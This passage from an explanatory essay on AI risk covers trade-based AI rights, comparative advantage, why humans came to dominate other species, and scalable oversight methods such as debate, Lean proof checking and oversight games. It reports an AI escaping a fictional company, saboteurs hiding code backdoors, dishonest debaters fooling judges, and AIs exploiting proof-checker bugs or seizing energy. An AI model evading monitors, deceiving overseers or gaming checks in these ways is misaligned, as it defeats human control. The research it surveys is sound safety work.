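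The proposal also requires people to give up some control in the hope of becoming safer. A company that can no longer delete a misaligned system at will is less able to stop it, and the system can spend its earnings on goals that nobody else wants. Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend keeping AI systems' permissions narrow so that they never acquire much power. Their approach seems better while it works, because it doesn't depend on the AI calculating that peace is in its interest. Salib and Goldstein's proposal becomes more attractive if people are already losing the ability to enforce those limits.

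### Comparative advantage and its limits

Trade can keep the peace only while people can offer AIs something useful. People could still have something to sell even if AI were better at every job, because of a principle economists have known for two centuries. Salib and Goldstein's example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant takes an hour and charges $300. The lawyer is better at tax returns, but doing her own would cost her $500 in lost work, so she saves $200 by hiring the accountant. The accountant has a comparative advantage, meaning that she gives up less to do the job.

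Suppose an AI can use an hour on a computer chip either to do research it values at $1,000 or to inspect 20 servers with a robot, and that a person is worse at both tasks.

| | Research per hour | Servers inspected per hour | Research lost per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | $1,000 | 20 | $50 |
| **Person** | $10 | 4 | $2.50 |

If the AI pays the person $20 a server to inspect 20 servers, it spends $400 and saves an hour of chip time worth $1,000, so it gains $600. The person earns $400 for five hours of work, instead of the $50 she could have made from research. Both would still gain if the AI were a thousand times better at everything, provided its chip time remained scarce.

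But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee her a living. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* points out that it tells us both sides can gain, and nothing about how they divide the gains. The AI will never pay her more than it would cost to do the job itself. If an hour of chip time is worth v, and in an hour the AI can inspect a servers and the person h, her highest possible hourly wage is

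v × h / a.

In the example, her highest wage is $1,000 × 4 / 20, or $200. If chips become so plentiful that an extra hour on one is worth only $1, her highest wage falls to 20 cents. She might accept that if nobody offered more, but she couldn't live on it. Salib and Goldstein emphasise that v could rise as AI improves, because its time becomes more valuable. But that wouldn't help her if the AI improved even faster at her job. If it became ten times better at research and a hundred times better at inspecting servers, her highest wage would fall from $200 to $20.

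People also use land and energy that an AI might want. *Comparative Advantage and AI* explains that the theorem of comparative advantage compares trading with leaving each other alone, so it doesn't rule out that a stronger party could do even better by killing the weaker one and taking its property.

A rough estimate suggests how strongly an AI could be tempted to take people's land instead of trading for their work. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that area might supply 15 kilowatts on average, enough to run about ten high-end AI chips continuously, which gives 240 hours of chip time a day. A person who inspects servers for eight hours saves the AI 1.6 hours of chip time. If the AI had plenty of chips and lacked only energy, her share of the cropland would be worth 150 times as much to it as her work.

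Salib and Goldstein accept this limit. They say that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people "starve in the dark". An AI short of chips would be less dangerous, because people don't need advanced chips to live and the AI could offer them energy in exchange. They add that a very capable AI might make energy abundant, for example by developing fusion power. But people can't count on the shortage being of chips rather than energy, and it could change from one decade to the next.

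If the law protected the person's claim to her land, she could rent it to the AI, buy food elsewhere and live well without inspecting anything. Secure property would therefore be worth far more to her than comparative advantage. But her security, like that of Hanson's retirees, would depend on whether powerful AIs had reason to uphold the law.

### Ants, dogs and people

People who doubt that AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks they misunderstand the reason, which is that we can't tell ants what we want or what we would pay. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, finding leaks or chasing other insects off crops. A million of them eat about two kilograms of food a day, so she guesses that someone could hire them for $5 a day to keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean. AI systems can talk to us, so they wouldn't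 have this communication problem.

Grace concedes that people might eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. Ants can get into places we can't, but AI may one day do everything people can do. One reader of her essay added that trade would also depend on nobody being able to build a cheaper replacement, such as ants bred to eat less and demand a smaller share.

Another reader pointed out that people communicate with dogs well enough to get useful work from them, but own and breed them instead of trading with them. A dog that performs in films may earn its trainer millions and receive only treats. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, but still took most of what those people produced. Communication makes trade possible, but a stronger party can still take what it wants. Salib and Goldstein's contract, property and tort rights address this problem if someone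 can enforce them against the stronger party.

Even creatures with no skills can offer to get out of the way. Grace notes that we would gladly put out a plate of honey if all the ants in the house left in return. In the discussion of her essay, one reader imagined ants offering to leave for $1 when killing them would cost $20. Another replied that a homeowner would probably regard this as extortion and refuse. Ants could move to the garden, but people would need an AI to leave them enough land and energy to live on. If the AI were short of land and energy, taking them would be much of what it gained by removing people.

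## What gave humans their dominance?

Humans can clear a forest whatever the gorillas in it want, but it isn't obvious which human trait made this possible. According to the second species argument, it was a small edge in cognitive ability, which suggests that AI with a similar edge could dominate humans. If humans owe their position mainly to something else, such as the knowledge they pass on to each other, the risk of AI dominance depends on whether AI has more of that than humans do.

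### How much bigger is a human brain?

A human brain weighs about three and a half times as much as a chimpanzee's, but elephants and many whales have bigger brains than humans. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted the neurons, the cells that process information, in half of an African elephant's brain and doubled the total. The elephant had three times as many as a human. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a region that helps coordinate movement, perhaps because a trunk with no bones is hard to control. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the region most involved in reasoning and planning, had only a third as many neurons as a human's.

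Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) used the same method in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. The chimpanzee's whole-brain figure comes from *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?*, and both chimpanzee counts are estimates.

| | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human** | 1.4 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
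| **Chimpanzee** | 0.4 kg | 28 billion | 8 billion |
| **African elephant** | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| **Minke whale** | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |

Humans come first only in the last column, and even that is disputed. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, reported that pilot whales have more cortical neurons than people. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite that estimate as over 37 billion but think the true number is around 3 billion, because the earlier researchers sampled too little tissue. Their own count for the minke whale was a quarter of an older one. If the high estimate for pilot whales is right, cortical neurons explain human dominance no better than brain weight does. The total for the whole human brain is better established, though Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion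 neurons*, had to defend it against critics of its small sample.

The size of the human edge over chimpanzees depends on the measure. Humans have twice as many cortical neurons and three times as many neurons overall, but they outnumber wild chimpanzees by roughly 30,000 to one. Genetic comparisons also depend on the measure. Where human and chimpanzee DNA line up, about 1% of the letters differ. Yet *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape's genome had no simple one-to-one match in another ape's, partly because repetitive stretches are hard to align.

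None of these numbers measures the difference in intelligence, which has no natural unit. An AI developer might double a model's size from one version to the next, but nobody knows whether that is comparable to doubling the neurons in a cortex.

### The same tests for toddlers and apes

A more direct approach is to give humans and apes the same problems. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. The children could talk but were years away from school. Each child or ape attempted 16 kinds of task over several days, for three to five hours in total. Some tasks were physical, such as keeping track of a treat as cups moved around, and others were social, such as following the tester's gaze or copying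 her solution to a simple puzzle.

The children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks but scored twice as high on the social ones. If humans were just more intelligent in general, the children should have led by about as much on both.

| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a treat | 23 | 74 | 38 |
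| Adding up quantities | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Telling from a rattle which cup holds the treat | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Pointing to the right cup for a helper | 72 | 74 | 73 |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, and that children use those skills to acquire most of what later sets them apart from apes. They acknowledge that humans might instead specialize in understanding unseen causes, including other people's thoughts, because the children also did better at some physical tasks with a hidden cause, such as the rattling cup.

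Much of the children's social lead came from copying, which the researchers tested with only three trials per child or ape. The overall social score averages three scales. Without the copying scale, the children's average falls from 74% to about 69% and the chimpanzees' rises from 36% to about 49%, so the children's lead shrinks from 38 points to 20.

The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average. A ten-year-old child can do long division, but an experiment on toddlers can't show how much of the progress between those ages comes from a better brain and how much comes from teaching.

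Results from other animals cast some doubt on the tests. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tests to 13 macaques and five baboons, which scored much like the great apes. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only at spatial understanding and tool use, despite having several times as many cortical neurons. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. Perhaps extra neurons add little to intelligence, but Schmitt and colleagues warn that tests aimed at human skills may miss real differences between other species.

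Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that humans have more general ability because their brains store and share more information per second than ape brains. They add that a large enough difference in degree can look like a difference in kind. In one experiment they describe, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned to solve two stages of a puzzle box by watching, but only children of three or four solved the third. A slightly better memory might therefore decide whether a three-step skill spreads through a group or dies with its inventor. If so, a small edge in general ability might have made human culture possible.

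### Knowledge that accumulates

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is the best-known advocate of the view that humans succeeded through culture. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue that people are clever mainly because they inherit an enormous stock of knowledge from earlier generations. Each generation learns much of what the last one knew, improves it a little and passes it on, which researchers call cumulative culture. Henrich and Muthukrishna point out that calculus, the radio and the telephone each had several independent inventors. This suggests that the knowledge they required was already in circulation and that no single genius was essential.

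In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich tells the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how people in South America learned to eat bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide. Rinsing it improves the taste but leaves enough poison to build up over the years. South Americans developed a long procedure that removes the poison, probably without anyone understanding why it worked, because healthier families did well and their neighbours copied them. When cassava reached Africa without the procedure, people there fell ill. Stranded European explorers, presumably no less intelligent than foragers, often starved in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years.

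A simple model shows how much depends on passing knowledge on. Suppose each generation invents a new skills and hands down a fraction f of all the skills it has. The stock grows until losses cancel out inventions, which happens at

a / (1 − f).

If each generation invents ten skills and passes on 90% of what it knows, the total levels off at 100 skills. If it passes on 99%, the total levels off at 1,000, so a species that is 10% better at passing on its skills ends up with ten times as many. Henrich and Muthukrishna add that larger populations have more potential inventors and are less likely to lose a rare skill by chance.

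A small edge could have made humans dominant, but in the model that edge is in teaching and learning. An individual in the species with 1,000 skills might be no better at solving a new problem alone.

### Why did it take so long?

The timing of human dominance is hard to explain by individual intelligence. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, but people began farming about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. For the first 96% of their history, they lived by hunting and gathering, with brains about as large as ours. A baby born 100,000 years ago could probably have learned physics if anyone had been able to teach the subject.

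Early humans were unusual apes. A reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that hunter-gatherers had sophisticated technology and already depended on culture to prepare their food. By the time farming began, people had reached every continent except Antarctica. Their dominance grew gradually, and they had been accumulating cultural knowledge since long before farming.

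The delay might also suggest that humans are not especially good at sharing knowledge. Evolution is slow, so the first species to build a civilisation probably began when it was only just able to. In that case, human language may be a fairly crude way to share knowledge, and AI could have plenty of room to improve on it. But the delay might have had more to do with climate or population size than with human ability.

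### A step that can't be repeated

The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, thinks this history undermines the comparison of the gap between AI and humans to the gap between humans and chimpanzees. He argues that humans differ from chimpanzees today mainly because humans went from having no symbolic language to having one, and from having no technology that builds on earlier technology to having a great deal. AI can improve on both, but neither can be introduced for the first time again, much as biologists after Darwin were left to refine his discovery of natural selection.

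Vinding therefore doubts that AI would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees. He quotes Robin Hanson, who argues that goldfish can't understand people because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can understand a lot about minds more capable than their own.

He also questions the common picture in which all humans are close together in intelligence and AI is far above them. His example is chess, where Elo ratings predict players' results against each other. An early beginner is rated about 300, Magnus Carlsen reached a record 2,882, and a perfect player might be rated about 3,600. The gap between the beginner and Carlsen is more than three times the gap between Carlsen and perfect play. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion.

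But a small distance on this scale can still be decisive. If a player's rating is d points below his opponent's, the average score he can expect per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

Against a perfect player rated 718 points higher, Carlsen could expect about 1.6 points from 100 games. He would understand the rules perfectly, and probably much of his opponent's play, but still lose nearly every game. Vinding gives good reasons to think people could understand a superior AI in general terms, but much weaker reasons to think they could compete with it successfully.

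AI doesn't have to repeat the steps humans took, because it learns from human writing and starts with much of what people have worked out. A human expert takes 20 or 30 years to train and eventually dies, whereas developers can copy a trained AI system in minutes with nothing lost. In the model above, f would then be 1, and the stock of skills would grow without limit. Books have already done something similar for human knowledge, but no one can read more than a tiny fraction of them. Another reader of the LessWrong essay imagines being awake for one day a month while everyone else carries on as normal. After a year he would have lived 12 days and would probably be hopelessly lost.

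However, Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that groups innovate best when their members think differently and aren't too closely connected, because otherwise everyone may settle on the same inferior idea. Electric cars made up more than a third of the cars manufactured in the United States in 1900, but largely vanished from American roads for a century after Ford's Model T beat them on price and range. A million copies of one AI system that instantly shared what they learned would be about as alike and as closely connected as a group can be. They might preserve knowledge perfectly but still have fewer new ideas than one would expect from a group that large.

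### Cleverer animals don't usually rule

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argues that intelligence by itself doesn't bring dominance, because the cleverest animal in a forest isn't necessarily in charge of it. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but leopards kill them, and chimpanzees do little to reshape the forest for their own purposes. Like the example of elephants and moths, this suggests that a species must cross some threshold before it becomes dominant. The essay's author has seen no argument that justifies being 90% confident that there is another threshold between people and future AI.

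Animals also fight less than they could. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price explained this with what is now known as the Hawk-Dove game. Two animals want something worth V. A "hawk" fights until one side is injured, at a cost of C, while a "dove" backs down from a hawk and shares with another dove. If C is greater than V, the share of hawks in the population settles at

V / C.

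If food is worth 2 and an injury costs 10, only a fifth of the animals will be hawks. If there were more, they would injure each other so often that doves would do better. This helps to explain why a stag will often yield to a rival without a fight, and the explanation doesn't depend on intelligence. But the restraint depends on each side being able to hurt the other, so it offers little protection to a species that can't fight back.

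Very unequal species can still benefit each other. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves roam close to their young. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone, apparently because rodents are easier to catch near geladas. The wolves may also keep other predators away. People could wipe out honeybees but look after them because they pollinate crops.

But counting the peaceful relationships in nature today makes the odds look better than they are, because the species that fared worst are extinct. Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand in about the 13th century and found several species of moa, flightless birds that could be taller than a person. The moas were extinct within about 200 years. Other species have died out because people wanted their habitat and paid no attention to them.

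### The Neanderthals

Our ancestors' encounter with the Neanderthals is the closest thing we have to a contest between near-equals. The Neanderthals had lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. They made tools, used fire and had slightly larger brains than ours. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, thousands of years after our ancestors arrived in Europe. The two groups interbred, and most people outside Africa still have about 2% Neanderthal DNA.

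Henrich told Patel that the newcomers might have been individually less able than the Neanderthals, who had larger brains, since larger brains usually go with greater problem-solving ability in primates. Ancient DNA suggests that Neanderthals lived in very small groups and that the newcomers belonged to a larger population, which could have supported better technology. Some researchers think the newcomers had bows and arrows. Henrich suspects that a package of tools and social practices gave them the advantage, but says "we definitely don't know exactly what it was".

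Whatever the advantage was, it didn't need to be large. Suppose the average Neanderthal couple raised two children to adulthood and the average newcomer couple raised 2.04, or one extra child for every 25 couples. The ratio of newcomers to Neanderthals would then grow by 2% per generation. If the two groups began equal in number and s is the newcomers' advantage per generation, the newcomers would outnumber the Neanderthals by R to one after

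ln R / ln(1 + s)

generations. With a 2% advantage, they would reach a thousand to one in about 350 generations, or nearly 9,000 years. With a 5% advantage, they would need about 3,500 years. Nobody alive at the time would have noticed either trend.

The newcomers might have had no advantage except numbers. Suppose a region has room for a fixed number of bands, and whenever one dies out, an offshoot of another band, chosen at random, takes its place. One group's bands will eventually fill the region by luck alone, and each group's chance of being the one that remains equals its starting share. If the Neanderthals had a tenth of the bands, they would disappear nine times out of ten. Inbreeding, sudden changes in climate and new diseases could each have made their survival less likely, and interbreeding would have absorbed some of the remaining Neanderthals.

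The disappearance of the Neanderthals therefore suggests that being roughly as intelligent as a competitor doesn't guarantee survival, but it is poor evidence that the more intelligent side wins.

More recently, the Inuit spread from northern Alaska to Greenland with dog sleds, boats and bows, and replaced a people called the Dorset, who had no bows. There was no known difference in intelligence between the two peoples. Henrich says the Dorset probably once had better technology, but began to lose the know-how as they spread out, their languages diverged and their communities lost contact.

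### What one case can show

Humans have large brains, language, skilful hands, long childhoods and a habit of living in groups, so their dominance alone doesn't show which of these traits was responsible. Cases where large brains occurred without other advantages are more informative. Neanderthals had large brains but small groups, and early humans had modern brains but little accumulated knowledge. Both cases favour culture over individual intelligence as the explanation. Some minimum of individual intelligence was presumably also necessary, since no chimpanzee has learned subjects such as algebra from humans.

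The human case does prove that one species can gain so much power that others survive only if it lets them, and that this can happen without anyone planning it. It says much less about how likely such an outcome is. Suppose someone starts with no idea how often a species with cumulative culture comes to dominate those without it. Under a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, after s successes in n cases, the estimated chance of another success is

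(s + 1) / (n + 2).

One success in one case raises the estimate from 50% to only 67%.

Even that estimate doesn't apply directly to AI, because people have cumulative culture too. Encounters between human societies may be a better guide. Some societies destroyed their neighbours, but Henrich notes that others survived by copying their neighbours' tools and practices. Gorillas could never have used human technology to defend their forests, but people can use AI to strengthen their defences, including against other AI, provided they can tell whether the systems they rely on are doing what they asked.

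## Can a weaker overseer check a more capable system?

People often check work they couldn't have done themselves. Someone who can't play the piano can usually hear when a pianist hits a wrong note. If people can check AI systems in a similar way, they might keep control of systems much more capable than they are. Researchers call the problem of checking such systems, and the methods for solving it, scalable oversight.

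### Why checking can be easier than doing

A bicycle lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations. A thief might need thousands of tries to find the right one, but checking a combination takes one try. A fifth dial makes the search ten times as long and the check about a second longer. On problems like this, the capability gap between the solver and the checker hardly matters, and neither does the solver's honesty, since a wrong combination won't open the lock.

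Other claims are harder to check. Suppose an AI system adds up a company's million transactions and reports the total. Checking the total directly means adding up every transaction again. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed avoiding this through debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge.

If a second system disputes the total, the judge can ask both systems for the total of the first half million transactions and the total of the rest. They disagree about the whole, so they must disagree about at least one half. The judge picks that half and asks them to divide it again. A list of N entries needs about

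log₂ N

rounds. After 20 rounds the two systems are arguing about a single transaction, and the judge can look at the receipt. A list a thousand times as long would need only ten more rounds.

The system that gave the wrong total can't escape detection by being clever, because a wrong total must have a wrong part, and the judge follows the disagreement down to it. More generally, complexity theorists have proved that if two debaters of unlimited ability both play as well as possible, a judge with limited time can settle any question that a computer with modest memory could settle in unlimited time.

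Real disputes may not meet the conditions of the proof. The honest debater has to know the right subtotals, which could take a huge amount of computation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a 2023 design in which the honest debater needs only a manageable amount, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more. The claim also has to break down into parts that the judge can follow, and a dishonest debater may make an argument so tangled that nobody can find the mistake. A 2025 design is meant to reduce that risk.

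The judge also has to get the last small question right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites recent theoretical work showing that a dishonest debater could win if the judge makes systematic errors. For example, a judge who always believes the more confident speaker would be easy to fool.

### A proof of 17 million lines

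The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude is the clearest case of people reliably checking work far beyond them. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Reading it at a line a second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half, but Lean's users certified it in a day.

They could do this because the proof was formal. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking, which doesn't require any insight into prime numbers.

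The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four things that people confirmed:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced it, well before anyone had a proof.
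2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

The volunteers ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code. They didn't have to trust Claude at any point.

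Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. An independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on and found no errors. Five days after the original, Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

Mathematicians knew that the proof was correct before they had a complete account of it that a person could read. By November 22, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, but the guide derived the Riemann hypothesis from 13 other hypotheses and proved none of them outright.

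The program that checks proofs can itself have bugs. In 2026 AI systems became very good at finding bugs in software, including Lean's kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says people began to worry that an AI might exploit such a bug to avoid the work of finding a real proof, though he had never seen one try without being told to. He supervised Claude as it wrote a new checker, con-leche, together with a formal proof that con-leche can't accept a false theorem (assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent). de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, adds that the official kernel checked that proof. The software that runs con-leche could still have a fault, so Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language. Several unrelated programs would now all have to wrongly accept a false proof for it to pass.

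### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to decide whether it is the statement they wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The two-line version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

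The kernel would reject any proof of that version, so the mistake would come to light. A statement that is weaker than people think is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept its proof. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. For about 38 of those, according to the Xena blog, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a hurried reader could easily assume so. A famous classification theorem in algebra also has a recent formal proof, and its statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions carefully.

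Most decisions have no equivalent of the statement in Mathlib. Suppose a city council asks an AI system for a housing plan. The councillors can't write down precisely what would make a plan good, and they disagree about it. The plan rests on forecasts rather than rules of logic, and nobody will know for ten years how well it has worked.

It is partly luck that AI has so far pulled furthest ahead of people in the fields where they can most easily check its work. That advantage will disappear if AI becomes much better than people at work that is harder to check, such as planning cities.

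### Oversight as a game between unequal players

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well oversight works as the capability gap widens. They modeled oversight as a game between a "Guard", usually the weaker player, and a "Houdini" that tries to get past it, and rated the players with the Elo formula used to predict chess results. When Houdini is rated 400 points higher, the formula predicts that the Guard will win one game in 11.

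Each AI model in the study had a general rating, taken from a website where people compare chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. It also had two ratings for each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. Engels and colleagues could then estimate how much a model's rating in each role changed with each extra point of general rating.

The researchers expected extra ability to improve results only between a lower and an upper limit. A toddler who gets slightly cleverer still loses every game of chess, and two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are. They tested this on a simple game in which players take turns to raise a count by one to four, and whoever says "21" wins. More capable models did better until they found the best strategy, which is to leave the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16, and extra ability brought no benefit after that. A cleverer opponent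 therefore has no advantage over an overseer who already knows a winning strategy.

Real oversight rarely has a known winning strategy, and the four main games were messier:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Who gained from greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mafia** | Five villagers must work out which player is secretly killing them | Both sides, the villagers more | 13.5% |
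| **Debate** | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right | The judge | 51.7% |
| **Backdoor Code** | An inspector must spot a flaw hidden in a program | Both sides, the saboteur much more | 10.0% |
| **Wargames** | A monitor must stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | The monitor | 9.4% |

At this gap, the overseer usually failed in three of the games and did barely better than chance in the fourth, debate. Debate had by far the highest success rate, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. Random play would almost never succeed in the other games.

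Engels and colleagues extrapolated these percentages by fitting lines to their results and extending them. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points, so no pair in the study was 400 points apart. The models also date from early 2025 and were only role-playing. In the wargame, another AI model narrated the story and decided whether the escape had worked.

The differences between the games are probably more informative than the percentages. In three of the four, general ability helped the overseer more than its opponent. Even in Backdoor Code, where more capable saboteurs produced more working flaws, the inspector caught about the same share of them. The size of the gap mattered in every game, but so did the rules, which people can choose.

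### One big step or several small ones

An overseer who can't check a far stronger system might check a slightly stronger one, which could then check the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. As an invented example, suppose people have a 60% chance of successfully overseeing a very capable system directly. They could instead go through four smaller steps, each with a 90% chance of success. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is

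0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%.

The chain is slightly better, but a small drop in each step's chance of success would make it worse. Four steps beat one step at 60% only if each succeeds more than 88% of the time. At 85% per step, the chain would succeed only 52% of the time.

Smaller steps are easier, but there are more of them to get wrong. Suppose a Guard has a 200-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game. The final target is 500 points more capable than the first Guard, so it starts with a lead of 300. The formula in Engels and colleagues then gives:

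| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 61% | 14% |

Two steps work best here, but they still fail more than 80% of the time. If Houdini has the advantage even over a Guard of equal ability, a single step appears to be best.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the steps are independent, which they may not be. If the second system in the chain is subtly dishonest and passes inspection, it will then inspect the third.

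People would also have to repeat the whole exercise as AI improves. If each round fails with probability p, and a failure is permanent, the number of rounds before the chance of still having control falls to one half is

ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p).

With one round every six months, a 10% chance of failure gives about three years and four months. A 1% chance gives 34 years.

### Debate in front of real judges

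In an early experiment on scalable oversight, Bowman and colleagues (2022) studied whether people could answer questions outside their expertise with an AI model's help. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had weak AI models judge debates between stronger ones. Debate worked better than consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

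Elasky and colleagues investigated when debate helps by giving AI models programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The last column below shows how much the critic raised the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score, from 0 to 100, reflects how well the judge recognises both right and wrong answers.

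| Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |

The size of the gap doesn't explain the pattern. The third and fifth pairs have almost the same gap, about nine points, but only the third benefited. Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. For example, a critic might point out an input that makes a program give the wrong output, and the judge can work through that input. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the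 judge, and the judge tended to treat the critic's objections as one more opinion. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest that a capability gap can help an overseer who has a strong critic.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique may be enough, at least where the answer is easy to verify.

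Carro and colleagues ran experiments, with 507 participants in all, in which people judged debates about scientific and technological developments that few know much about. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers to a related question. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

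Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the sessions, accuracy did not really change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate is encouraging because the judges had to overcome their own misconceptions, but their final accuracy was only 7.6 percentage points better than guessing. Groups of human judges who voted, with some votes weighted more heavily, reached 65.3%.

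Debate had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy. In one set-up, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. This matters because people can't judge millions of debates, so any large-scale use would need AI judges.

Some judges may do better when AI advisers cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement together, step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, but two stronger judges did about 3% worse, apparently because they could learn something from watching the advisers attack each other's arguments.

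*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in everyday use of AI, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. This arrangement, called consultancy, resembles none of the methods above. A patient who asks a chatbot about a lump in her neck, for example, has no second model checking the answer, though she could ask another chatbot to find fault with it.

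Another option is to combine several weak overseers. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) had a group of them score each action a stronger AI agent proposed and compare it with a cautious alternative. The system became more cautious after each bad outcome and relaxed after good ones. On programming tasks, the weaker overseers kept a deliberately hostile agent's harmful actions close to a target rate. However, the guarantee covers only the average over many actions, so the first bad outcome could still be a catastrophe. The method also requires somebody to notice each bad outcome.

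### Strong pupils with weak teachers

Overseers also need to train AI systems, and a weak overseer will sometimes mark answers incorrectly. In 2023 Burns and colleagues studied this problem by training strong AI models on the answers of weaker ones. The strong models sometimes outperformed the weaker ones despite being trained on answers that included mistakes, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation.

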